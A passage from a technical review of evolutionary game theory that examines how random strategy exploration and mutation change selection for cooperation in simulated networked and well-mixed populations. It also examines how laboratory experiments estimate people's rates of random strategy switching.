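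Takesue also mixed imitators with individuals who looked only at their own payoffs. These individuals were likely to switch strategy when they earned less than their aspiration level, the payoff they considered good enough. A few of them among many imitators harmed cooperation by breaking up clusters, much as random switches do. The more frequent exploration was, the fewer of them it took to suppress cooperation.

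Populations made up mostly of individuals who change strategy when dissatisfied were much less sensitive to exploration. When defection spreads, defectors earn little from each other, become dissatisfied and try cooperating. Imitators surrounded by defectors can't respond this way because they have no cooperators to copy.

Low aspirations could even make these individuals useful to imitators. With an aspiration level of 0.1 per neighbour, or 0.8 in total, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns 1 and so keeps cooperating with a probability of 88%. With 0.5 per neighbour, it would almost certainly switch. At an exploration rate of 0.1, which ruined cooperation among imitators alone, individuals with low aspirations kept cooperating and gave nearby imitators stable partners. Mixed populations then often had over ten percentage points more cooperation than expected from combining the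 results for each type alone.

Large clusters that appear secure can be vulnerable to much rarer switches. In *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions* (2025), players on a lattice can cooperate, defect or solve a problem alone. With β = 10 and an exploration rate of one in 10,000, random defectors entered the cooperative clusters and broke them up, and the individual solution then took over. The lattice was 240 by 240, so this rate produced about six random changes per generation across the population. Under strong selection, a single change can start a cluster's decline, so the total number of changes can matter as well as the rate per individual.

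In *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025), where payoffs change with behaviour, cooperation also collapsed when random defectors appeared too often inside clusters. Cooperation could still dominate if random changes were rare and strongly biased towards it, but that bias also raises the level of cooperation expected without selection.

### How random switches unseat a hub

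On an unequal network with summed payoffs, the effect of a random switch depends on which node makes it. With T = 1.25 and β = 0.1, a cooperating hub with 40 cooperating neighbours earns 40. If a neighbour with only two links switches to defection, it earns at most 2.5, and when it next compares payoffs with the hub, it returns to cooperation with a probability of about 97%. Random switches of this kind are therefore quickly reversed.

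If the hub switches to defection, its payoff rises to 50. A neighbour with two links looks at the hub in half of its updates, and when it does, it copies the hub about 99% of the time. Within a few generations, most such neighbours defect too.

The hub then loses 1.25 for every neighbour that copies it, but recovery is slow. A cooperating neighbour with six links whose other five neighbours all cooperate earns 4.75, so it outscores the hub only when at most three of the hub's 40 neighbours still cooperate. Even then, the hub compares itself with that neighbour in only one update out of 40. If this is the only neighbour worth copying, the hub needs about 40 generations on average to find it.

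At μ = 0.01, a hub switches at random about once in 100 generations, which leaves time for such a recovery. At μ = 0.1, it switches about once in ten generations, so random changes come faster than copying can restore cooperation. The hub may return to cooperation at random, but if its neighbours have become defectors by then, it earns −10 and is likely to copy one of them. These figures are only illustrative, because hubs differ in size and may have several successful cooperators nearby.

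The harm from exploration also depends on how common cooperators already are. *How mutation alters fitness of cooperation in networked evolutionary games* (2017) compares regular networks with scale-free networks, which have a few large hubs and many individuals with few links. Exploration did most harm on regular networks when cooperators were common and formed large clusters that it could break up, but on scale-free networks it did most harm when cooperators were rare, perhaps because hubs surrounded by cooperators can withstand random defectors nearby.

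Ichinose and colleagues simulated scale-free networks with T = 1.25 and β = 0.1. Without exploration, the outcome depended on the starting mix. Runs that began with 80% cooperators ended with an average of 97%, and runs that began with 20% ended with an average of 19%. The 19% is an average over 500 runs, of which 93 ended in full cooperation and 407 in full defection.

At m = 0.01, cooperation averaged about 47.5% from both starting points. Exploration therefore removed a state of almost full cooperation, but it also kept some populations from becoming all defectors. Whether it lowered cooperation depends on which starting point is used for the comparison.

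The gradient performed poorly here, predicting a stable share of 14% at m = 0.01 when the simulations gave 47.5%. Ichinose and colleagues explain that the gradient depends on how many individuals cooperate, not on whether the hubs are among them. A population with 30% cooperators can move towards full cooperation if they occupy the hubs and towards full defection if they do not.

### Critical exploration rates

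In *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos used gradients to study the same game at exploration rates from 0.0001 to 1. Their scale-free networks also had 1,000 individuals with an average of four neighbours each.

When exploration was rare, the simulations had two stable shares of cooperators, one high and one low, with a tipping point between them. As exploration increased, the tipping point moved until it met one of the stable shares, and both disappeared. Above this critical rate, only one stable share remained, so the starting mix no longer affected the outcome.

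Above the critical exploration rate, the network's effect depended on selection intensity. At β = 10, the gradient looked like that of a well-mixed population. At β = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the network made cooperation less common than in a well-mixed population. This is probably because, once clusters are gone, a cooperator on a network still helps the neighbours who compare themselves with it, whereas in a large well-mixed population its help is spread over everyone.

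At β = 0.1, the high stable share persisted at the critical rate, whereas Ichinose and colleagues calculated a single low stable share at m = 0.01 for the same game, type of network and selection intensity. The results may differ because Pinheiro and colleagues calculated the gradient at the hundredth generation, while Ichinose and colleagues averaged it over roughly the first hundred, including the period before cooperators had gathered around hubs. Critical rates calculated from gradients are therefore less reliable than final shares from long simulations.

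### Exploration that declines over time

People may explore a lot in a new situation and less as they gain experience. To model this, Pinheiro and colleagues started populations at an exploration rate of μ = 1 and reduced it by 5% at regular intervals until it reached 0.00001, after about 225 reductions. They compared the final level of cooperation with that in populations that never explored.

Cooperation always ended lower after a period of declining exploration, and it disappeared when the selection intensity β was above 0.5. A slower decline in exploration reduced cooperation more, except at the weakest selection, where the speed soon stopped mattering. Cooperation held up best at intermediate selection intensities, with β between about 0.1 and 0.5.

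The order of events explains why the effect lasts after exploration has almost stopped. Frequent exploration breaks up clusters and leaves the population with a single stable share of cooperators. Under strong selection, that stable share moves towards zero as exploration declines, and the population's actual share falls with it. The high stable share reappears once exploration drops below the critical rate, but by then the population is below the tipping point for reaching it. A population that starts half cooperative and never explores has a better chance of sustaining cooperation, because its cooperators can form clusters at once.

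The harm done by exploration depends on who explores. Pinheiro and colleagues divided individuals into Leaders, who had more than two thirds as many neighbours as the best-connected individual, and Followers, who had fewer. When Followers explored more than Leaders at β of about 0.1, cooperation was up to 50% higher than with no exploration. This fits the role of hubs, since a cooperative hub corrects its neighbours' random defections and spreads cooperation to places where it had died out.

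The benefit depended on selection intensity. Under weak or strong selection, every combination of constant exploration rates gave less cooperation than no exploration. When exploration declined over time, cooperation could reach 100% if Leaders reduced their exploration faster than Followers did, but only at suitable selection intensities. A single population-wide exploration rate therefore predicts the outcome poorly on a network with hubs.

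### Offers in well-mixed and grouped populations

A model of a different game, the ultimatum game, shows that the same increase in random changes can have opposite effects with and without population structure. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a resource, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents who inherited an offer and the lowest offer they would accept. To reproduce, agents had to accumulate enough resources and wait a minimum time between births. The population was either well mixed or divided into groups that split in two when they reached a maximum size, which was set between 20 and 100. Each setting had ten runs of 1,000 generations.

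With a mutation rate of 0.01 for each inherited trait, agents offered about 20% of the resource in well-mixed populations and typically 40% or more in grouped ones. Raising the rate to 0.1 increased offers by about seven percentage points in well-mixed populations but reduced them in grouped ones, with larger drops in larger groups.

Mutation alone can explain the increase in well-mixed populations. If a mutated offer is equally likely to take any value from nothing to the whole resource, mutation pulls the average towards 50%. This should also raise the average in grouped populations, which was a little above 40%. Since that average fell instead, mutation must have weakened the selection for generous offers there.

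Schank and Miller argue that groups with few rejected offers produce more offspring and split more often, which favours generous offers and low demands. Frequent mutation probably reduces the differences between groups, because every group then contains some members with high demands who reject most offers. The result resembles the loss of clusters on a network, but it is not a reversal in the same sense, because Schank and Miller compared average offers at different mutation rates and did not test whether selection raised or lowered offers relative to a neutral baseline.

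### How far the simulations agree

In the prisoner's dilemma simulations where everyone explores at the same rate, populations that cooperate well without exploration lose cooperation under moderate exploration. This holds for summed and averaged payoffs, on lattices and scale-free networks, and whether exploring players flip their strategies or redraw them. In each case, cooperation falls because random defectors spread where random cooperators would fail.

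Not all the evidence supports Ichinose and colleagues' conclusion that mutation always has a negative effect. In their own model, a population of defectors can regain cooperators only through mutation. Exploration by Followers can raise cooperation on scale-free networks. In the repeated games studied in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), cooperation in larger populations is highest at an intermediate mutation rate.

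A loss of cooperation is also weaker evidence than a reversal. Mittal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of a reversal in the prisoner's dilemma, because they searched for the payoff at which cooperation crossed one half, but they found it only on unequal networks. In Ichinose and colleagues' results, cooperation crosses one half on regular networks at T = 1.005. Takesue's results imply a crossing on a lattice where S equals P, the border of the prisoner's dilemma. Pinheiro and colleagues' critical rates mark the point at which the starting mix no longer affects the outcome, and selection need not reverse there.

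These studies are also not fully independent tests, since nearly all use pairwise comparison and Pinheiro took part in two. But the exact results for regular networks predict a reversal in ordinary prisoner's dilemmas under death-birth updating. The simulations support the general mechanism, but they do not show how well the death-birth thresholds hold under strong selection.

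## Models in which exploration does not reverse selection, or helps cooperation

Nearly all the reversals so far come from models with unbiased exploration, copying between neighbours and only two strategies. In some models that lack one or more of these features, exploration leaves the direction of selection unchanged, and in others it makes cooperation more common.

### Two strategies in a well-mixed population

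Exploration can break up clusters only where there are clusters. In a well-mixed population, what each strategy earns depends only on how many cooperators there are. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved that cooperation is then the more common strategy in the long run exactly when

R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2),

where N is the population size. This is the structure-coefficient condition with the well-mixed value σ = (N − 2)/N, and Antal and colleagues showed why neither unbiased exploration nor selection intensity changes it. The donation game never meets it, so cooperators remain a minority.

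The proof relies on a symmetry. In a snowdrift game with T = 11, R = 10, S = 3 and P = 1 among 18 individuals, the two sides of the condition are equal. If j individuals cooperate, a cooperator earns (27 − 3j)/17 more than a defector on average. This difference is 9/17 with six cooperators and −9/17 with twelve. A population with six cooperators is as likely to gain one as a population with twelve is to lose one. Unbiased exploration has the same symmetry, so the population spends as much time at six cooperators as at twelve, and the long-run average is nine. Raising R or S raises the average above nine, and raising T or P lowers it below nine.

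This argument requires that payoffs from different partners add together, and that payoffs affect updating only through the difference between the two strategies' payoffs. Pairwise comparison meets both requirements. Birth-death updating with fitness that rises linearly with payoff meets the second only under weak selection, because reproduction depends on the ratio of the two fitnesses.

When selection is strong, exploration can therefore change the direction of selection under birth-death updating without any population structure. Suppose 1,000 individuals play a stag hunt with R = 5, T = 3, P = 2.9 and S = 1, and fitness equals payoff. A lone cooperator has about a third of the fitness of the defectors around it (1 against 2.9), while a lone defector has three fifths of the fitness of the cooperators around it (3 against 5). Cooperators are therefore much less likely to take over than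 defectors, and when exploration is extremely rare the population almost always consists of defectors. When nearly all newcomers choose at random, the population stays close to an even split, where cooperators earn 3 and defectors 2.95, so average cooperation is slightly above one half (about 50.05% for u = 0.9).

Antal and colleagues do not give this example, but it follows from their equations. Here exploration turns selection towards cooperation by changing which mixtures of strategies occur, without changing who meets whom.

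### Players who weigh their own alternatives

In the model in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, each player compares its payoff with what it would have earned from the other action, instead of copying others. In an additive game, this difference does not depend on what anyone else does. The donation game is additive because cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by c per partner, so the benefit b does not affect the comparison.

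Let δ be the total cost of cooperating to the player, and let μ be the probability of a random move to cooperation and also of a random move to defection. The player then cooperates with probability

(1 − 2μ)/(1 + e^(βδ)) + μ.

With β = 5, this gives:

| Cost of cooperating, δ | μ = 0 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.8% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| −0.1 (cooperating pays) | 62.2% | 59.8% | 52.4% |

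The threshold stays at δ = 0, and mutation only makes the change across it more gradual. In the long run the players' choices are statistically independent, even on a network, so cooperators do not form clusters that exploration could destroy.

The paper's theorem does not cover stag hunts, which are not additive, but a symmetry argument like the one for well-mixed populations does. In the earlier stag hunt with R = 1, T = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −0.2, on a network where each player has four neighbours, selection under pairwise comparison turned against cooperation at a flip probability of about 0.29. If the same players weigh their own alternatives instead, cooperation stays above one half at every symmetric exploration rate.

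When T is raised to 0.8, a lone defector among cooperators and a lone cooperator among defectors each lose 0.2 per link compared with matching their neighbours. The two strategies are then symmetric, so the average share of cooperators is one half. Lowering T back to 0.5 makes cooperation more attractive. In a stag hunt, each additional cooperator also makes cooperating more attractive to its neighbours, so the average rises above one half. The game and the network are the same as before, but players no longer copy each other.

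### Strategies that respond to a partner's behaviour

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did earlier. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

*Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) compares tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection under weak selection in a well-mixed population. Mutation is unbiased, so each strategy would average one third of the population without selection. Unconditional cooperators never exceed one third when mutation is rare. When mutation is very frequent, they exceed it if b/c is above (4m − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of rounds. This threshold is about 4.3 for ten rounds, so at b/c = 5, moving from rare to very frequent mutation makes selection favour unconditional cooperation,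 the opposite of the reversal on networks.

Frequent mutation keeps unconditional cooperation, defection and tit-for-tat about equally common, so about a third of everyone's partners use tit-for-tat. These partners cooperate with a cooperator in all ten rounds, but a defector can exploit them only in the first. Cooperators therefore do better than defectors. Tit-for-tat does better still, and it remains more common than unconditional cooperation.

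Mutation has a much larger effect when selection is stronger. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) simulated well-mixed populations of up to 200 players who used pairwise comparison with β = 10. A strategy consisted of two probabilities of cooperating, one after the partner had cooperated and one after the partner had defected. With probability u, a player picked a new strategy at random. If all players chose strategies at random, average cooperation would be exactly one half.

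When the exploration rate u was 0.0001, there was little cooperation unless the benefit was more than twice the cost. When u was about 0.01, cooperation was high even below that ratio, a pattern Tkadlec and colleagues call the hump. When u rose above roughly 0.1, cooperation fell close to zero, then climbed towards one half as behaviour became random. Relative to the baseline, selection opposed cooperation when exploration was very rare, favoured it at around 1%, and opposed it again at higher rates.

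### How a few defectors protect cooperation

Three strategies are enough to produce this pattern: unconditional defection, unconditional cooperation and generous tit-for-tat, which always repays cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. In one of Tkadlec and colleagues' examples, b = 1, c = 0.7 and generous players forgive one defection in ten. When two non-defectors meet, each earns 0.3 per round. A defector earns 1 from an unconditional cooperator but only 0.1 from a generous player.

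Suppose exploration is very rare and everyone is generous. A mutant who cooperates unconditionally earns the same as everyone else, because the two strategies act differently only against defectors. Unconditional cooperators can therefore spread by chance. Once they make up more than about 22% of the population, a single defector earns more than 0.3, and defection takes over. It is then difficult for generosity to return, because generous players do better than defectors only when they make up at least 26% of the population and the rest defect.

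Regular exploration helps at both points. It keeps a few defectors in the cooperative population, and they exploit unconditional cooperators far more than they exploit generous players. If 5% defect, a generous player earns about 0.03 more per round than an unconditional cooperator. With β = 10, an unconditional cooperator that compares itself with a generous player copies it with a probability of 58%, while the reverse probability is 42%. This constant selection against unconditional cooperators removes them before there are enough of them to let defection spread. When defectors are in the majority, exploration also keeps adding generous players, which makes it easier for them to reach 26%.

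In this example, random choice alone gives 57% cooperation, because two of the three strategies are cooperative. Populations of 100 behaved as follows:

| Exploration rate u | Most common strategy | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 or less | Unconditional defection | Close to zero |
| About 0.025 to 0.06 | Generous tit-for-tat | About 90% |
| Somewhat below 1 | Unconditional defection | Below 57% |
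| 1 | All three equally common | 57% |

Defection wins at very high exploration rates because exploration introduces unconditional cooperators faster than selection can remove them. Against an equal mix of the three strategies, a defector earns 0.37 per round, a generous player 0.18 and an unconditional cooperator −0.03. Frequent exploration can therefore turn selection against cooperation in a well-mixed population too, if players have more than two strategies.

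Tkadlec and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the set of strategies. When they replaced unconditional cooperation with a second copy of unconditional defection, cooperation was high at all sufficiently low exploration rates. With only defection and generous tit-for-tat, the hump and the valley disappeared. Both remained when half of all mutations led to defection, so the result does not depend on mutations favouring cooperative strategies.

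Variation can also help cooperation when it is not heritable. In another version, players occasionally used a random strategy in a game, but others could copy only their usual one. Cooperation still rose, though usually by less than with heritable variation. With the three strategies and c = 0.7, non-heritable variation never raised cooperation above 50%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from meeting varied partners, before anyone copies them. *When and how does mutation-generated variation promote the evolution of cooperation?* (2019) calls this the direct effect of mutation and shows that it can allow cooperation to evolve in games with a fixed number of rounds.

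### Small and large populations

The same amount of exploration can stabilise cooperation in a large population and destabilise it in a small one. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* measures how long populations stay cooperative or defecting before they change. Raising the mutation rate shortened the periods of defection at every population size, up to the rate at which random changes overwhelmed selection. With 100 players it also shortened the periods of cooperation, but with 500 or 1,000 these stayed about as long or became longer.

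The paper attributes the difference to diversity. A large population can hold many cooperative strategies at once, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. With 1,000 players and β = 100, populations were cooperative nearly all the time at mutation rates between 0.005 and 0.05. Above 0.05, they spent nearly all their time at intermediate levels of cooperation.

Population size mattered most when cooperation had a high cost. With a cost of about 95% of the benefit and players who remembered two rounds, median cooperation was 54% among 100 players, 97% among 1,000 and 99% among 10,000. These simulations mostly drew new strategies with probabilities of cooperating close to 0 or 1. That choice does not favour cooperation over defection, so the baseline is still one half, but it makes effective strategies easier to find, and uniform random draws gave much poorer results.

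### Exploration that favours one strategy

Biased random changes move the neutral baseline away from one half, so a cooperative majority can exist even though selection opposes cooperation.

García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, analysed a well-mixed population in which mutation is so rare that each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arises. The time the population spends cooperating depends on how often cooperative mutants arise times their chance of taking over, relative to the same product for defectors. For any finite selection intensity, sufficiently unequal mutation rates can outweigh any disadvantage in the game.

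In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 among 100 individuals, with a selection intensity of 0.01, García and Traulsen's method gives a lone cooperator 36% of a lone defector's chance of taking over. With equal mutation rates, the population therefore cooperates about 27% of the time. If mutations to cooperation are five times as common as mutations to defection, it cooperates 64% of the time. With the same mutation bias, it would cooperate 83% of the time if payoffs had no effect, so selection still works against cooperation even though cooperation is the more common strategy.

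Strong selection is much harder to outweigh. At a selection intensity of 0.1 in the same game, mutations to cooperation would have to be about 27,000 times as common as mutations to defection for cooperation to reach a frequency of one half.

The baseline also depends on how players update. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions*, an individual chooses at random with probability μ, and a random choice is cooperation with probability ν. Otherwise, it considers copying a neighbour. If payoffs and reputations had no effect, copying would leave average cooperation unchanged, so the baseline would be ν on any network and at any exploration rate above zero. Under introspection dynamics, players who ignore payoffs choose either strategy with equal probability when they do not mutate. If they mutate to cooperation with probability 30% and to defection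 with probability 5%, the baseline is 62.5%. With the same mutation probabilities, a player with β = 5 and a cost of 0.1 cooperates about 54.5% of the time, which is above half but below the baseline.

The simulations with reputation varied ν from 0.3 to 0.7 and μ from 0.01 to 0.1, on square lattices and on small-world networks, which are lattices with some links rewired at random. The baseline level of cooperation rises from 30% to 70% across this range of ν, so 60% cooperation would suggest selection against cooperation at ν = 0.7, while even 40% would suggest selection for it at ν = 0.3. Because reputation also affects copying in this model, comparing results with the baseline would measure the joint effect of payoffs and reputation.

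A bias in random exploration can also change the direction of selection. In the snowdrift game with 18 players, cooperators earn more than defectors when fewer than nine people cooperate and less when more than nine do. When nearly all choices are random and 70% of random choices are cooperative, the population stays near 13 cooperators, and selection pushes cooperation below its baseline. If only 30% are cooperative, the population stays near five cooperators, and selection pushes cooperation above its baseline. The direction cannot change this way in the well-mixed donation game, because defectors always earn more.

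With more than two strategies, it also matters which strategies can mutate into which. García and Traulsen studied eight strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each defined by three choices: its first move, its response to cooperation and its response to defection. Cooperation was much less common when a mutation could alter only one of these choices than when any strategy could mutate into any other. Tit-for-tat differs from unconditional defection in two choices, so it could no longer arise directly in a population of defectors. The neutral baseline is one eighth for each strategy in both cases, so the loss of cooperation reflects a change in how selection works.

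### Conditions for the reversal on networks

These comparisons suggest that, with two strategies and unbiased exploration, the reversal requires individuals to take their strategies from others, and usually from those close to them, because players who only weigh their own alternatives do not form clusters. Copying or inheritance must also make cooperators more likely than defectors to receive help. A network can do this, and so can recognition by phenotype, even in a well-mixed population.

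Competition must also be local, but a cooperator must get more help back from its own cluster than it gives to its rivals. Death-birth updating meets this condition on many networks when exploration is rare, while birth-death updating never meets it on symmetric networks.

Exploration does not always harm cooperation, even when players copy their neighbours and form clusters. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,500 players in a donation game. Players could send a free signal before the game and base their choice on their partner's signal, which gives eight strategies. On lattices, small-world networks and random networks with about four neighbours per player, average cooperation was highest at an exploration rate of about 0.001.

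With less exploration, populations could remain stuck in defection for long periods. Occasional random changes introduced players who signalled and cooperated only with others who signalled. These conditional cooperators formed the outer edge of clusters and protected the unconditional cooperators inside. Higher exploration rates broke up the clusters before they could grow.

Exploration barely helped in well-mixed populations. On scale-free networks, cooperation was nearly complete without exploration, and more exploration steadily reduced cooperation. The benefit also disappeared on lattices when Song and colleagues made conditional strategies too costly to survive. Only unconditional cooperators and defectors then remained, and exploration could not sustain cooperation.

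## How often people change strategy at random: laboratory measurements

Exploration can turn selection against cooperation among people only if they explore often enough. On a large tree-like network where each individual has four neighbours, under weak selection and death-birth updating, the critical exploration rate is about u = 0.12 when the benefit of cooperation is five times its cost. Genetic mutation is normally much rarer than this. Laboratory games suggest that people explore much more often than genes mutate, although it is hard to tell a random change of behaviour from one made for a reason.

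### An argument from public goods games

In a public goods game, each player can pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among everyone, including those who paid nothing. Each player gets back only part of their own contribution, so paying nothing always earns more, but everyone does better if all pay than if nobody does. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) reports that about 20% of players pay in anyway when nobody can punish them for refusing, a figure from the biologist Manfred Milinski. If players only copied those who earned more, contributions would disappear, so Traulsen and colleagues concluded that exploration rates above 10% are reasonable for humans.

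Their model shows how much exploration is needed for this argument to hold. A player either picks a strategy at random or looks at one other player's strategy and copies it if that strategy earned more. In a large, well-mixed population of contributors and non-contributors, only about 5% of players contribute when the exploration rate is 10%. The rate has to be about 35% for 20% of players to contribute.

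That calculation assumes that nobody contributes for any other reason. If some people contribute because they think it is fair or because they expect others to, the true exploration rate is lower. The paper also deliberately uses "exploration" broadly, to include acting emotionally and trying to outwit others. The 20% figure is therefore evidence that people do more than copy success, but it does not show how much of their behaviour is random.

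### Sixteen people on a lattice

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, looked at individual decisions instead. They divided 400 first-semester biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn into 25 groups of 16. In 15 groups, each student had a fixed position on a virtual 4 × 4 lattice whose opposite edges join, and so had the same four neighbours throughout. In the other ten, the computer moved everyone to a random position after each round. The students knew which kind of group they were in.

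Each group played 25 rounds, and in each round a student made one choice that applied to all four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each, and two defectors earned €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. This is a donation game with b = €0.30 and c = €0.10 (b/c = 3), plus a fixed €0.10 for each player per encounter. After each round, students saw their own choice and payoff and those of their four neighbours. They received their total earnings in cash.

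Students in the groups with fixed neighbours made 5,760 decisions to keep or change a strategy. In 1,445 of them, the student and all four neighbours had just made the same choice. A student who switched then could not have been copying a neighbour, so Traulsen and colleagues counted the switch as exploration. Students switched 25% of the time when all five had defected and 28% of the time when all five had cooperated.

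The second measure was the share of all 5,760 decisions in which a student did not choose the strategy that had just earned the most among the student and the four neighbours. This share began at 38% and fell by about 4% of its value per round, which gives about 15% in round 25. A random choice between two strategies matches the most successful one half the time, so Traulsen and colleagues doubled the share to estimate how often students chose at random.

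Both measures can be converted to u, the probability that a student redraws a strategy at random. When everyone around a student has the same strategy as the student, copying changes nothing and a random redraw changes the strategy half the time, so u is twice the rate at which such students switch.

| Measure | Observed share | Implied u |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounded defectors who switched (1,400 decisions) | 25% | 0.50 |
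| Surrounded cooperators who switched (45 decisions) | 28% | 0.56 |
| Choices that did not match the most successful strategy, start of the game | 38% | 0.76 |
| The same, round 25 | 15% | 0.30 |

If exploration is instead a flip to the opposite strategy, the first two rows give μ = 0.25 and μ = 0.28 directly. The switching rates cannot show which description is better, but the choice changes the estimated share of decisions made by copying from about half with redraws to about three quarters with flips.

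The margin of error for the surrounded cooperators is seven percentage points, so the data do not show whether cooperators or defectors explore more. The reported margin for defectors is only one point, which is probably too small because the calculation assumes that the 1,400 decisions were independent, when they came from at most 240 students who influenced one another.

To measure selection intensity, Traulsen and colleagues used the 4,315 decisions in which at least one neighbour had played the other strategy. They compared the student's payoff with that of the highest-earning such neighbour and fitted the Fermi function. With payoffs in euros, the fit gave β = 1.20 ± 0.25, so a student would switch with probability 77% if that neighbour had earned one euro more and 23% if one euro less. With payoffs in units where c = 1, β is 0.12.

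Payoffs therefore influenced the students' choices, but students often did not copy the more successful strategy. Traulsen and colleagues consider this selection intensity high enough that weak-selection results may not always apply. They also found that defectors were less likely to switch than cooperators. At equal payoffs, their separate curves for the two groups give a switching probability of about 53% for cooperators and 31% for defectors.

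Cooperation began at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with changing ones, then declined in both. Traulsen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two treatments after correcting for testing many rounds. They then simulated players who chose at random at the estimated, declining rate and otherwise copied their most successful neighbour. The simulated cooperation levels were close to those in the experiment and almost the same with fixed and changing neighbours.

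### The same students, with and without fixed neighbours

The 2010 paper analysed individual decisions only for the fixed groups. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues used the same data to compare both treatments in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012). They found no significant difference in how students responded to payoffs, how often surrounded students switched, or how quickly that switching declined. Median earnings were also similar, at €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with changing ones.

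This follow-up also shows that the second measure of exploration overstates copying. About 75% of choices matched the most successful strategy nearby, but that strategy was almost always defection, so anyone who defected appeared to be copying success, whatever their reason. When Grujić and colleagues kept each student's choices but shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, the percentage that matched was only slightly lower. The difference was statistically significant, so there was some sign of copying, but much less than one would infer from the 75% figure.

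*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, which reports a larger lattice experiment, also found that more than 70% of choices looked like copying the best neighbour, but cautioned that chance alone could produce such matches. In its simulations of pure copying, cooperation either disappeared or became nearly universal, depending on the starting point, and never settled at the level seen in the experiment.

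Since the most successful strategy was nearly always defection, the share of "unexplained" choices was nearly the same as the share of cooperative choices. The fall in unexplained choices from 38% to 15% may therefore reflect declining cooperation more than declining exploration. The 2010 simulations were also bound to come close to the observed level of cooperation, because their players cooperated almost only when they chose at random, and the estimated rate of random choice was nearly the same as the rate at which students cooperated.

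The result about structure depends less on this estimate. Grujić and colleagues fitted three update rules to the data and simulated each on small and large lattices. One rule was copying the best neighbour with some random choices, and another was a Fermi rule with random switches. In the third, moody conditional cooperation, the chance of cooperating depends on the player's own last choice and on how many neighbours cooperated. With the fitted values, fixed neighbours did not raise cooperation under any rule. Structure helped only when players copied the best neighbour and hardly ever chose at random. In that case, cooperation on a large enough lattice fell at first and then recovered as clusters grew, while with changing neighbours it fell to zero.

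Whether or not the students switched strategies at random, their behaviour, as measured, would therefore prevent clusters of cooperators from forming. Grujić and colleagues caution that the outcome could differ with other payoffs.

### Other reasons for an unexplained switch

The data fit moody conditional cooperation well. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, while students who had just defected were less likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had. Defectors were therefore most likely to switch when all their neighbours had defected, and cooperators were least likely to switch when all their neighbours had cooperated. So the 25% rate probably overstates how often defectors in mixed neighbourhoods switch without copying anyone, and the 28% rate probably understates it for cooperators.

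*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* proposes that people learn from whether their own payoffs meet their aspirations. A surrounded defector earned €0.40 per round, the least a defector could earn, so dissatisfaction might explain the switch. In that model, too, population structure had little effect on the results.

Some people may play a mixed strategy, such as cooperating at random in a quarter of rounds. Their changes of action would then look like exploration even though their strategy stayed the same, so the measure would overstate how often people adopt new strategies. This cannot be the whole explanation if everyone mixes in the same way. With the mix above, people would defect in 75% of the rounds after they had cooperated, but surrounded cooperators did so in only 28%.

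People could also differ in how often they switch at random. If half of the surrounded defectors never switched and the rest tossed a coin, the average switching rate would be 25%, the same as if everyone had u = 0.5. Such an extreme split is unlikely, because only five of the 240 students with fixed neighbours defected in every round and none always cooperated. Smaller differences could still be hidden in the average.

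Pressing the wrong button by mistake also counts as exploration in the models, so it does not bias the rate for surrounded students. But one mistake can count twice in the other measure, which counts choices that copying success cannot explain. A cooperator who defects by mistake among four cooperators earns €1.60, more than any neighbour, so copying success cannot explain a return to cooperation in the next round either. Mistakes that people correct at once also do less damage to a cluster of cooperators than the lasting changes in the models.

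A cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate earns €1.20 but could earn €1.60 by defecting. Traulsen and colleagues point out that students might defect deliberately to profit before a neighbour does, or because they expect others to exploit the group soon. They can see the gain in the payoff table without seeing a neighbour defect first. Counting these decisions as random overstates exploration and understates the influence of payoffs.

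**Replies to earlier rounds.** A surrounded defector might cooperate to coax the neighbours back to cooperating, or in response to something that happened several rounds earlier. Either would also make the estimate too high. Coaxing makes more sense when the neighbours stay the same, but surrounded students did not switch significantly more often in the fixed groups, so coaxing is unlikely to account for most of the switches.

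**Habit**, by contrast, could make the laboratory estimate too low. In death-birth models, u is the share of random choices among updates in which an individual either copies a strategy or picks one at random. The laboratory measures divide the number of random choices by all rounds, including those in which a student repeated the last choice without considering it. If such rounds were common, random choices made up more than 0.5 of the real updates.

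### How strongly do people respond to neighbours?

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, ran a similar experiment that helps separate copying from other responses. It had 144 participants, again in groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 lattice, and lasted 50 rounds. The payoffs were 5 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 6 for a defector against a cooperator, who got 0, so b/c was 5. Participants in five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while those in the other four saw only the choices.

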